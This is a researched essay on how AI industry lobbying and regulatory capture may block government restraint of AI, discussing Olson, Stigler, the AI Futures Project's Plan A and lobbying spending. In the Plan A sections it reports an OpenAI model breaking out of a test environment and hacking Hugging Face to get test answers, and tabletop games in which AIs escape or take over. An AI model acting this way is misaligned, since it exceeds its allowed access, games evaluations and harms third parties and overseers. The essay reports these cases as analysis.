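# Industry lobbying and regulatory capture as obstacles to government restraint of AI

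## What do lobbying, capture and state-led restraint mean?

State-led restraint of artificial intelligence is binding government action that limits how companies develop or release AI systems. It ranges from requiring companies to publish safety information to stopping the training of more capable systems altogether. Many proposals for surviving the arrival of very capable AI depend on governments taking one of the stricter steps. The companies these measures would restrict, especially the frontier developers that train the most capable models, have reason to resist them and the money to do so.

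Lobbying is the organised attempt to influence legislators or officials through direct contact, information, campaign money or public advertising. Regulatory capture is the more serious charge that an industry has, by its own action, steered law or its enforcement away from the public interest and towards its own. Since 2024, critics of the AI industry have alleged lobbying or capture in four episodes: the veto of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill; a push for federal law to override US states' AI laws; election spending by industry-funded super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates; and the European Union's delay of parts of its AI Act.

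### A ladder of restraint

The measures open to a government form a rough ladder, and the cost generally grows with each rung.

1. Disclosure duties make a developer publish what it knows about a model's capabilities and risks, and how it manages them. The developer pays in staff time and lost secrecy, which is little beside the cost of training a frontier model.
2. Audits bring in an outsider to check the developer's practices. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments make AI companies buy oversight from private regulators holding a government licence, so the company pays the fee. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, prefers a voluntary scheme whose members gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Some of the cost could then fall on people whom the misuse injures,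 since they would lose a defendant to sue.
3. A power to block a release lets a government keep a finished model off the market, for instance after a test finds it dangerous. The developer has already paid for the training, so every week of delay costs it revenue. Its customers wait too.
4. Licensing reverses the default: nobody may train or release a model above some threshold without permission. Established developers pay to comply, but newcomers may suffer more, because they need the licence before they have any income. Ball warns that a threshold set at today's frontier will in time cover smaller firms that may be unable to comply.
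5. Compute caps limit the computing power that a developer may use. They also hurt chip makers, cloud companies and investors in data centres. Governments already use hardware as a lever: the United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips since October 2022. Ball describes a bolder possibility, a "Compute Reserve" that would adjust the world's supply of computing power much as a central bank adjusts money.
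6. A halt forbids development beyond some level of capability, for a time or indefinitely. Developers and investors lose the growth they have paid for, users lose whatever the next models would have done for them, and governments give up a technology they may be counting on for economic and military strength.

On most rungs, only a few companies bear the direct costs. Ball counts this as an advantage for regulators, who can easily identify the firms, but it also makes it easier for the firms to coordinate with one another.

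### Why a few companies organise and the public does not

In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* overturned the way students of politics had commonly seen policy for much of the twentieth century, as a sum of pressures. On that view, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* recounts, one could in principle count the people on each side of an issue, weight them by how strongly they felt, and add up the result. A rule that benefits hundreds of millions of people should then easily prevail over the opposition of five companies.

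Olson argued that a shared interest gives no individual a reason to act on it. Whatever a campaign wins for a group goes to every member, including those who did nothing, so each does best to let others contribute. His dictionary entry on the theory, *collective action* (Olson, 2008), starts with an industry of two equal firms. Each firm keeps half the gain from any lobbying it does for the industry and can see what the other is doing, so the two have reason to bargain until their joint effort suits them both. Each member's share of the gain falls to a tenth in a group of ten and a millionth in a group of a million, where nobody notices whether anyone else has contributed and the bargaining never starts.

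Some invented numbers show how lopsided this becomes. Suppose a proposed AI safety rule would cost five firms $1 billion each and give 330 million people $20 billion worth of safety, or about $60 a head. The rule is plainly worth having, since its benefits exceed its costs by $15 billion. But a self-interested person or firm will contribute to the fight over it only if

change in the chance of success × personal benefit > cost of contributing.

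Suppose also that either side can shift the rule's chance of passing by five percentage points if it spends $10 million, and by proportionally less if it spends less.

| | One firm, opposing the rule | One resident, supporting it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal stake | $1 billion | about $60 |
| Contribution | $10 million | $20 |
| Change in the chance of success | 5 percentage points | 1 in 10 million |
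| Expected gain | $50 million | $0.000006 |
| Worth contributing? | Yes | No |

A smaller donation would still not be worthwhile for a resident, because each dollar given returns a tiny fraction of a cent to the resident, while each dollar the firm spends returns five dollars to the firm. Yet the public as a whole has far more to gain than the firm. Spending $10 million on the public's side would be worth $1 billion to it (five per cent of $20 billion). Ten cents from each resident would raise $33 million, but no resident has a selfish reason to contribute.

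This logic also applies to AI, even though someone who fears a catastrophe values safety at much more than $60. A resident who valued the rule at $1 million would still expect only ten cents back from a $20 donation. At these odds, the donation would make selfish sense only if the resident valued the rule at more than $200 million.

The five firms have a milder version of the same problem. If a second $10 million would shift the odds by only half a percentage point, it would be worth $25 million to the five firms together but only $5 million to each, so no firm will spend it alone. A trade association that divides the cost among the firms solves this. Without one, Olson expected the member with the largest stake to pay most of the cost while smaller members benefited from its spending, a pattern he called the "exploitation of the great by the small".

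Large groups do sometimes organise. Olson explained this by selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors receive or penalties that only non-contributors face. A union may make membership a condition of the job, for example, or a medical association may give its members journals, referrals and insurance. Beneficiaries of AI safety have nothing so obvious to offer each other. People also act from motives other than self-interest, and *The Logic of Collective Action and beyond* (Congleton, 2015) adds that politics, technology and culture help determine which groups organise, along with group size and economic stakes.

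Elections can also prevent free riding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that when people vote on whether everyone must pay for a shared good, nobody can free ride on the result. But voters rarely vote on a single rule. They choose representatives who will decide thousands of questions, and a voter with $60 at stake in one of them has little reason to study it. Business therefore has an advantage in what the political scientist Pepper Culpepper calls quiet politics, policymaking that voters do not follow.

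### From Stigler's theory to tests for capture

In 1971 the Chicago economist George Stigler built a theory of regulation on the idea that compact groups of producers organise better than scattered consumers. He took this idea from Olson, according to ProMarket (2021), a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire their own regulation, which is designed and operated mainly for their benefit. He accepted that some rules burden an industry, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought them exceptional.

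In Stigler's account, industries acquire regulation in something like a market, by supplying the votes and resources that political parties need. If a legislator refuses favours to ten large industries, all ten will work to elect someone more obliging, while the voters who gained a little from each refusal will hardly notice. Stigler thought that industries most want the state to control the entry of rivals. His example was the American quota on imported oil, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year. The industry would have been equally content with $2.5 billion in cash, except that new entrants would have claimed a share of it, so refiners preferred the quota.

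Stigler's evidence was uneven. He found that in the early 1930s American states set looser truck weight limits where farmers owned many trucks and where longer rail hauls left railways less exposed to competition from trucks, which fits his theory well. He was less successful at predicting when states began licensing occupations, and conceded that those results were "not robust". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that Stigler's article does not contain the phrase "regulatory capture", now attached to his name.

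If regulation serves the companies it regulates, one response is to regulate less. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) makes this argument about AI, drawing on Stigler and Olson. He expects companies such as Google and Facebook to shape any rules written to constrain them, and would mostly leave AI to long-standing general law on fraud, contract and injury.

The main correction to Stigler comes from Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who argue in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014) that people diagnose capture far too easily. For example, scholars have for decades quoted an 1892 letter as proof that the railroads had captured the Interstate Commerce Commission. In it, Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railroad president to keep the new commission because it satisfied the popular demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing. Carpenter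 and Moss reply that the letter proves only that one interested lawyer predicted capture. They also criticise Stigler for inferring a law's purpose from its effects, because nearly every policy enriches somebody, whatever its purpose.

They ask anyone who alleges capture to do the following:

- give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could prove wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
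- show that the industry intended the move and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

This standard is hard to meet, and they accept that it will miss some real capture. The case that comes closest is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new trunk airlines between 1938 and Stigler's article, but even there they doubt the proof of intent and action.

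Capture also comes in degrees. If the firms win exemptions from the invented safety rule that cut its cost to $2 billion and its benefit to $8 billion, the public still comes out $6 billion ahead, though it could have had $15 billion. Carpenter and Moss call this weak capture. In strong capture, the industry has bent the rule so far that the public would be better off with no rule or an entirely new one. This difference matters for Dickinson's conclusion because weak capture is a reason to repair a rule rather than abolish it.

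Stigler had in mind industries that use regulation to shut out competitors. Carpenter and Moss also describe corrosive capture, in which firms make rules weaker than the public interest, or the statute itself, would require. Of their amendments to Stigler, this one matters most for AI. One of their examples is preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law. In the 1990s and early 2000s, two federal banking regulators ruled that state mortgage laws did not bind the banks and thrifts they supervised. In the closing chapter of the same book, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to weaken rules is now probably far more common than industry campaigns for more regulation.

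Most people who watch AI policy closely share that worry. For the 2024 paper *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed experts in government, universities and civil society. In a majority of the 17 interviews, experts raised the fear that capture would produce weak AI rules or none. Ball, who opposes a central AI regulator, likewise observes that technology companies have seldom lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out. He fears instead that other interests, such as lawyers, health care and media companies, would use such a regulator to slow a technology that threatens them.

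### Influence on legislators, capture of an agency and structural power

An industry can get the policies it wants by persuading or pressuring the people who write laws, by swaying the agency that applies them, or without asking anyone. Critics often call all three capture, but each has different evidence and different remedies.

Companies try to influence legislators in ways such as meetings, draft amendments, donations and threats to fund an opponent. Some of this is useful. Wei and colleagues note that regulators need the technical knowledge companies hold. A developer that persuades a legislator to drop an unworkable clause has lobbied, but it has not captured the legislator.

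Capture of an agency happens later, when officials write and enforce detailed rules. It can happen without corruption, because officials may hope for jobs in the industry or gradually adopt its outlook. In a technical field, they may also know less than the firms they oversee, and Ball thinks deference is then hard to avoid. Most countries have little AI-specific enforcement to capture yet, but the measures on the upper rungs of the ladder would depend on the agency that issues the licences or checks the caps.

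Structural power is the influence a business has without lobbying, because governments depend on its investment, jobs or technology. Duck of Minerva's *Behind Structural Power Lies Structuring Power* (2016), a post on a political science blog, credits Charles Lindblom with the argument that companies in a capitalist economy decide where capital goes, so politicians must pay attention to them. Politicians need the votes of people who want jobs. A minister who has not been lobbied, but drops a licensing bill for fear that a developer will build its next data centre abroad, has yielded to structural power.

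Governments depend on AI companies for more than jobs. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes a supply chain in which a few chip and cloud firms can ration scarce capacity or refuse to serve a whole jurisdiction. The dependence is mutual, since governments can restrict exports and no firm controls every stage of production. *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action* (2025) argues that states also have an incentive to remove obstacles for AI companies that strengthen them against other states. Limits on donations or on officials' later employment would not address either this dependence or the rivalry between states. In practice the categories overlap, because a company that threatens to leave is using its structural power to lobby.

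How well the word "capture" fits AI therefore depends on the case, and writers on AI apply very different standards. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) counted 249 instances of 27 patterns of "corporate capture" in 100 articles published around the EU AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits. Claims that regulation stifles innovation were among the most common. By Carpenter and Moss's tests, such a claim is an attempt at influence, and becomes evidence of capture only if it then moved policy against the public interest. Wei and colleagues are more cautious, and warn that an accusation of capture can be premature while the debate is still open. Most of their interviewees, speaking in early 2024, did not think industry had captured US policy on general-purpose AI.

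Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests reading the public interest from the statutes a legislature has enacted, so that an investigator can measure a regulator's conduct against them. Most of the AI disputes concern bills that have not passed, which provide no such standard. Carpenter and Moss accept that an industry can capture legislation as well as agencies, but they think deregulation that voters can punish at elections is less likely to qualify as capture. For a vetoed bill such as SB 1047, "lobbying" or "influence" is usually the safer word. The EU had already enacted its AI Act when it postponed parts of it, so the original text provides a baseline, and investigators can turn to who wanted the delay and whether their efforts caused it.

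## What do plans for AI restraint assume about industry?

A transition plan is a published proposal for how the world should get from present AI to superintelligence, or avoid it, without catastrophe. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. Most of these plans call for government measures on the higher rungs of the ladder of restraint, so they depend on political will, the readiness of those in power to accept a policy's drawbacks, including the damage its opponents can do to them. Frontier developers could do them a great deal of damage if they opposed a policy.

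The most detailed plan is *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) by the AI Futures Project, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *Plan A* describes, year by year, what governments should do instead.

### How Plan A treats the companies

In the scenario, AI dominates the American presidential election of 2028, and in 2029 the president makes a deal with China. Both countries declare their AI chips and let inspectors into their data centres. They stop new training for about six months while they install the monitoring, then allow slow progress until the mid-2030s, when they pause with AI at roughly the level of top human experts. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. If the deal collapses, each side can destroy the data centres the other has built since the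 deal began.

The plan's harshest requirement for the companies is "total research transparency". Developers would have to publish how they train their models, including their algorithms, though their customers' conversations would stay private. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, predicts that the leading companies will dislike this because they would lose market share. In a July 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo himself said this was probably the least likely part of the plan to happen.

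Plan A does offer industry something in return. It projects that even with the slowdown, the economy could nearly double every year. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the plan, argues that powerful AI would create a surplus big enough to satisfy everyone. But the leading developer would have to share that surplus with competitors who had just received its algorithms. It would take a large and certain loss in return for one share of a gain spread across everyone. On Olson's logic, the companies furthest ahead would still have good reason to fight the plan.

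In *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work*, published a day after the plan, the AI Futures Project predicts "tens of trillions of dollars" of economic pressure from industry against regulation, and immense public pressure for it. The team admits that it knows much more about AI than about its politics. It invites others to design a regulator that "won't get captured" and to look for versions of the plan that would be easier to achieve politically.

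Transparency is also the plan's main protection against capture. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a legal publication, that regulators are few, may lack expertise and might be "bought or captured to some extent". If all frontier training is public, outside scientists can spot dangers that the regulator has missed or ignored, and can see whether it is punishing one company for something it tolerates in another. This is a good protection against the capture of an agency, but only once the agency has a law to enforce. It doesn't help legislators pass that law against well-funded opposition.

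At that earlier stage, the plan relies on a storytelling convention that Alexander describes: the United States is wise "by narrative fiat", while its rivals have to behave believably. Much effort therefore went into explaining why China would sign. It is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. American firms are easier to deal with in the story. In Alexander's summary, the two governments simply tell the chip designers and factories to supply only licensed customers. He points out that something like this already happens, presumably meaning export controls, but those controls leave American developers free to buy as many chips as they can afford.

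Kokotajlo expects AI to dominate the 2028 election because, as he told Lawfare, AI companies could by then be the largest in the world and spend more on data centres than the United States spends on its military, even if current trends slow. Growth on that scale might well alarm voters, but it would also give the companies far more money for politics. They would have more structural power too, because a president who halted their investment could cause a recession.

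### What the tabletop exercises tested

The AI Futures Project has run about 100 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of presidents, company leaders and AIs, and act as they think their character realistically would. Most start a few months before AI can automate AI research, and cover about a year in six or seven turns. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that in most games the United States races China, the companies race one another, and the president and the companies struggle for power. The public "is very angry, but usually doesn't accomplish much". Leaders often reverse course after a shock, such as an AI escaping from its data centre, but usually too late.

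In one game, AIs at several companies warned that they might be unable to make the next generation of AIs pursue the goals its developers intended, and recommended a pause. The human chief executives told them to go faster, because otherwise a competitor would win.

These results show how informed people expect a crisis to unfold, which is weaker evidence than a real crisis would be. The game's length may also explain some of the public's failure, since a year leaves little time for an angry public to vote anyone out or for a legislature to pass a difficult law. But Kokotajlo thinks AI could move this fast, in which case real voters would be just as short of time.

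Only about ten of the exercises tested Plan A, and these went much better on average. But they began after the United States and China had informally agreed to the plan, so they could not show whether industry would have prevented that agreement.

In roughly two of the games, governments restricted computing power but did not make research transparent, and they made little progress on alignment over several years. A new administration then "let off the brakes", AI development sped up, and misaligned AIs took over. AI companies that fail to block restrictions at first can therefore wait for a friendlier government.

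Kokotajlo and his co-authors put the odds of something like Plan A happening at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of the answers to its test. After the incident, Kokotajlo's estimate for the plan rose from 15% to 18%, according to his interviewer at Lawfare. Over the same period, he cut the odds of "Plan D", in which the United States simply races ahead, from 30% to 20%. The incident evidently reduced his expectation of an unrestrained race much more than it raised his expectation of a deal.

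### Regulating at home before a deal with China

Within three weeks of publishing Plan A, Kokotajlo had changed his mind about the order of its steps. He told 80,000 Hours that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then ask China to match it. This was partly a response to the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who had argued that domestic concerns might drive AI policy more than rivalry with China does. Kokotajlo now stressed that many Americans already want AI regulated whatever other countries do. China would also take an American proposal more seriously if the United States had already made some sacrifices. There may also be no time to negotiate first. He thinks AI research is as likely as not to be fully automated by the end of 2028, before the deal in his scenario.

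In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four ways to begin:

- a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making developers use all their computing power to serve customers;
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for customers and 25% for safety research that the developer must publish;
- a rule that developers may use only older models, perhaps those that finished training at least nine months earlier, to help with AI research;
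- a limit on the existential risk that each developer may run, perhaps 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

How much this would hurt depends on the option. Kokotajlo guesses that frontier developers now spend about half their computing power on research and training. The 70% and 25% minimums would leave 5% for making models more capable. He also suggested a milder rule to 80,000 Hours, with 80% of computing power for customers and 20% for research and training. He thought it might slow progress by 25–50% while making AI slightly cheaper to use, so developers would keep their customers and could earn more from them in the short run.

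Starting at home probably exposes the plan to more lobbying, because it gives American companies back their best argument, that restraint will let China win. They can hardly argue this if China has agreed to slow down as well. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, since they learn so much from American models. But it also estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States stopped completely. With so little time available, companies could make a rule nearly useless by delaying it for a few months, without having to defeat it.

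The AI Futures Project believes the government could today require companies to slow down with almost no preparation, although it accepts that some of its proposals may need legislation. A reader commenting on the project's post objected that no existing law allows any of this. Agencies have only the powers Congress has given them, and no statute explicitly mentions limits on training runs or the allocation of computing power. If the reader is right, every option the project lists would need legislation from Congress, which companies already lobby.

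However, the original order would not have avoided Congress either. A formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators could block it. A president could make an executive agreement instead, but the next president could abandon it. Since Plan A leaves each country to regulate its own companies, the United States would still need domestic rules. Starting with those rules means fighting industry earlier, when voters may care less about AI, but it also lets the government make a smaller demand first.

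The August proposals deal with company pressure more directly than the original plan does. They rank the risk limit as the best of the four options if a government can carry it out well, because it would slow companies only where slowing down made them safer. It is also the option most exposed to the industry. The proposals concede that companies would press the assessors to find their models safe, and that an institution able to resist this is hard to build. A company could also bribe officials to overlook a breach of its computing quota, but that would be easier to catch than a biased judgement about risk.

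### How the other plans compare

Ryan Greenblatt, one of Plan A's authors and chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had earlier made political will the organising principle of his own Plans A to D. His Plan A is for a world with enough will for a strong international agreement. In Plan B, the US government wants to buy time but has no such agreement. In Plan C, only the leading company is willing to spend its lead on safety, and in Plan D only a small group of people inside it takes the danger seriously. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. If those figures are right, moving ten percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A would reduce the overall risk by nearly four points:

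0.10 × (45% − 7%) = 3.8 percentage points.

An industry campaign that shifted the probability by the same amount in the opposite direction would do equal damage. Greenblatt's scheme has a plan for each level of political will, so it doesn't assume a cooperative government, but it takes that level as given.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a draft international agreement in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would cap the scale of AI training, track chips and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence. MIRI says the political will for this does not yet exist. *A Narrow Path* (2024), from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes preventing superintelligence for 20 years through national licensing and prohibitions, followed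 by an international oversight system.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the AI data company Scale AI, instead expect states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that looks likely to succeed. This does not require a government to defeat its own industry, because the threat comes from abroad. But the companies could ask their government to protect the data centres and press on.

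| Plan | What the state must do | Who must agree | How it deals with industry | What creates the political will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project's Plan A | Prevent rapid automated AI research, track chips, make developers publish frontier research | The United States and China, then other countries with major AI programmes or chip industries | Expects heavy pressure, and uses transparency to expose a captured regulator | Alarming events and an election about AI, with a wise US government assumed |
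| MIRI's draft agreement | Cap training, track chips, ban research towards superintelligence | A coalition led by the United States and China | Binds companies through national law and checks how they use their chips | Does not yet exist, as its authors concede |
| Greenblatt's Plans A to D | Anything from an international slowdown (A) to very little (D) | Anyone from several governments to a few employees of one company | Makes separate plans for governments and companies that will accept less restraint | Taken as given |
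| *A Narrow Path* | License development and prohibit superintelligence for 20 years | National governments, then an international body | Binds companies through licences and prohibitions | Concern about extinction, which ControlAI also tries to create by lobbying legislators |
| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Deter rivals, stop dangerous AI from spreading, strengthen domestic industry | Nobody needs to sign, but rivals must believe the threat | Treats industry largely as a source of national strength | Fear of a rival's superintelligence |

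### Do the plans assume the political change they need?

Critics say Plan A leaves out the hardest part, which is how it would win political support. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's launch post wrote that, in the plan, the country's leaders seem by 2028 to have adopted the AI safety community's view that AI policy is inseparable from competition with China. The reader thought most politicians see these as separate issues. On Astral Codex Ten, another reader called the plan "a work of fantasy" and asked who could put such a deal together, saying it would take a right-wing president with firm support from the right and at least a little trust from the left.

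The first of these readers also doubted that a government frightened enough to make the deal would leave AI in private hands. It might take over the companies instead, because a takeover would be the most dramatic promise a candidate could make in an election about AI. If so, the companies have even more reason to keep AI from becoming a central election issue, though they might accept Plan A as the lesser evil if it became one.

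Plan A is meant as a recommendation, not a forecast, and Kokotajlo agreed with Lawfare that its scenario assumes the government follows the advice. He defends this approach, which he calls "scenario scrutiny", on the grounds that working through a policy year by year exposes flaws that an abstract proposal hides. He says people who would rather muddle through should have to describe their own path in the same detail. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, an essay that praises the plan but finds gaps in it, critics are asked to compare the plan with real alternatives and not a "hazy but pleasant fantasy".

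This is a fair defence of the method. To find out whether a policy would work, one has to assume that somebody adopts it, and people who give their own plan odds of 5–20% are hardly naive. But anyone deciding whether to spend money or effort on the plan also needs to know what could raise those odds, and a scenario that assumes the government will cooperate is a poor guide to that.

Proponents of these plans also argue that what is feasible can change very fast. Alexander cites Milton Friedman's view that real political change happens only in a crisis, when the advantage goes to whoever has a plausible plan ready. A commenter discussing the AI Futures Project's launch post made a similar case for preparing now, arguing that a sudden surge of political will is one of the likelier ways for humanity to get lucky.

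There are some signs of change. According to IFP, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to slow automated AI research. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that politics had gone better than he expected. In *AI 2027*, the leading AI company captures the US administration, but he said the real administration had clashed with Anthropic and seemed readier to confront AI companies than he had predicted. He wondered, though, whether it would have done the same if OpenAI had been in the lead.

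The early months of the COVID-19 pandemic show how quickly a crisis can change what is politically possible. In January 2020, hardly anyone in Washington was planning for lockdowns or mass cash payments, but by the end of March, Congress had passed a relief law worth about $2 trillion. That law gave businesses money, however, while Plan A would take away the leading developers' main advantage over their competitors, at a time when Plan A expects these firms to be among the richest in history. The companies can also prepare for a crisis and have a milder plan of their own ready when it comes.

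*Plan A by AI 2040* predicts that the companies' displeasure will matter less as voters give AI more weight when they judge politicians. Much of the plan's political case depends on this prediction. The AI Futures Project's own exercises give it little support, because the public in them was usually furious but usually lost anyway.

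## How does the AI industry influence governments?

Companies can try to shape a rule long before and long after legislators vote on it. They argue in public about whether a problem exists, advise the bill's drafters, press legislators to change it, and later deal with the agency that enforces it. Almost all of this is legal, and oil, drug and tobacco companies did much the same before AI companies existed.

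### From private meetings to public arguments

The most familiar method is direct lobbying, by a company's own staff or by lobbyists it hires. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $2 million on direct lobbying in the second quarter of 2026. Its lobbyists met members of both houses of Congress and White House officials about subjects including export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026).

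Lobbyists get such meetings partly because they know things that officials need to know. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, said in Axios' *How AI swallowed tech lobbying in 2025* that demand for education about AI had "shot through the roof". People in Congress wanted ideas on questions as specific as how to make AI software for farming reliable. A company can answer such a question accurately and still serve its own interests by choosing which facts to include.

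A company has more direct influence if it can supply the wording of a rule. Meta tried to add a clause to the Kids Online Safety Act, a US Senate bill, that would have given its industry complete immunity from child safety and privacy claims, according to Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026). Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, thinks the clause was meant to end thousands of lawsuits. That bill mostly concerns social media, but companies also helped draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Birhane and colleagues cite criticism that the code grew weaker with each draft, until its protections for human rights were optional. This is suspicious, but it does not prove that the companies caused the change.

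Companies also hire people who used to work in government and who know both the rules and the officials applying them. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, cites Rich Glick, a former chairman of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which has considerable influence over how data centres get their electricity. His consulting firm represents the Data Center Coalition, whose members include OpenAI and Anthropic, in rule-making discussions at PJM, which runs the wholesale electricity market in all or part of 13 US states. In France, Cédric O, a former minister for digital affairs, became a shareholder in and adviser to the AI developer Mistral.

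Some people advise the government while still running a company. The heads of Meta and Nvidia sit on the White House's AI advisory council, as does the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

Funding research is a slower way to influence governments. Technology companies pay for doctoral programmes and joint grants, and employ academics who still publish under a university's name. They also sponsor the main conferences on the harms of algorithms. Birhane and colleagues name three of these conferences. Two of the three published the studies of capture by Birhane's group and by Wei and colleagues, so sponsors evidently don't control everything that appears there. They may have more influence over which questions researchers study, since a few companies own most of the data and computing power that AI research needs. Wei and colleagues describe academics and think tanks as intermediaries through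 whom a company can reach policymakers indirectly.

Finally, companies try to change what people think the argument is about. Three of their most common claims are that regulation stifles innovation, that a rule is needless red tape, and that the national interest requires AI to advance quickly. The AI Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group founded in November 2025 whose members include Microsoft, Google and ExxonMobil, makes the last claim when it promises to "fortify our nation's security in the AI race against China". If officials accept this, they start to see an objection to a new data centre as a threat to national security, and objectors have much more to prove.

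The industry's opponents can use the same argument. Mitch Glazier, the head of the Recording Industry Association of America, has told Congress and the White House that weaker copyright protection for music would mean "giving away American IP to the rest of the world". But AI companies have more chances to be heard. Birhane and colleagues cite an analysis of New York Times coverage of AI, which found that 67% of the quotations came from technology companies and 6% from civil society.

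### How much lobbying is there?

In 2022, about one in ten US federal lobbyists reported working on AI. By 2025, more than one in four did (3,570 of 13,699). Tanglis and O'Grady counted them by searching lobbying reports for mentions of artificial intelligence, autonomous vehicles or data centres. Nine-tenths of those counted for 2025 had mentioned AI itself.

Many lobbyists have several clients, and counting each lobbyist once per client raises the 2025 total to 6,110. Companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of that total, and unions, universities, advocacy groups and other clients accounted for the remaining 18%. The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55.

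However, these clients do not form a single AI industry. Software and services companies made up less than a third of the corporate total. The 30 organisations with the most AI lobbyists include Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association, which may care a lot about AI in shops, films or hospitals but very little about who is allowed to train a frontier model.

Spending figures give a better view of the companies that restraint would affect most. The table below combines Issue One's 2026 figures with the 2025 figures in its *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*. Anthropic's 2025 total comes from Bloomberg Government's *Lobbying Spending Splurge Rockets Trump-Linked Firm to the Top*. All figures cover federal lobbying on every subject, including tax, privacy and competition law.

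| Company | 2025 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.3 million | nearly $6 million |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.6 million | $5.3 million |
| Microsoft | $10.1 million | about $3 million |
| Nvidia | $5.0 million | $1.25 million |
| Anthropic | $3.1 million | $1.97 million |
| OpenAI | $3.0 million | $1.2 million |

The older technology companies still spend the most on lobbying, but the AI specialists' spending is growing much faster. In 2025 OpenAI's spending rose by nearly 70% and Anthropic's by more than 330%, while Nvidia spent almost eight times as much as in 2024. Together, the six companies paid for 324 lobbyists in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

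In July to September 2026, the period covered by the latest filings, Meta again spent the most on lobbying of any large technology company, at $5.9 million (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (POGO, 2026). POGO, a watchdog group, seems to count differently from Issue One. Its growth rate implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, whereas Issue One's figures add up to $4.4 million. The growth is therefore more reliable than the exact amount.

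Even the higher figure is small for companies of this size. AI companies, executives and investors have put far more into elections, over $180 million ahead of the 2026 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

### What US disclosures leave out

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 makes lobbyists report who worked for a client, which subjects they raised and how much the client paid. They don't have to say whether they supported or opposed a bill. If two companies each spend $1 million, one asking for stricter safety standards and the other for weaker ones, the public sees $2 million of lobbying on AI safety. POGO notes that AI companies disagree about regulation and that some favour more oversight.

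The reports also do not divide the money by subject. In *Feeling the Elephant*, a blog post from the Cambridge AI Safety Hub, cainhillier examines a report from late 2024. Microsoft paid $60,000 to an outside firm, whose three lobbyists included former congressional staff and a former Justice Department employee. They reported discussing AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance, competition policy and two patent bills. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the $60,000 went to lobbying on AI, or which legislators and staff the lobbyists spoke to.

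Searching the reports for keywords creates further problems. "Safety" may refer to children on social media or to an AI that escapes human control. cainhillier also found that nearly all the filings that seemed to concern federal preemption of state AI laws were really about banks and other financial institutions.

Totals for "AI lobbying" can be much too high. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates almost $130 million in payments to lobbying firms for 2025. This figure includes the full value of reports that mention AI among other subjects, and the search terms include robotics and smart glasses. It also includes money spent against AI companies. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million that year, and the American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers paid registered lobbyists more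 than Anthropic did.

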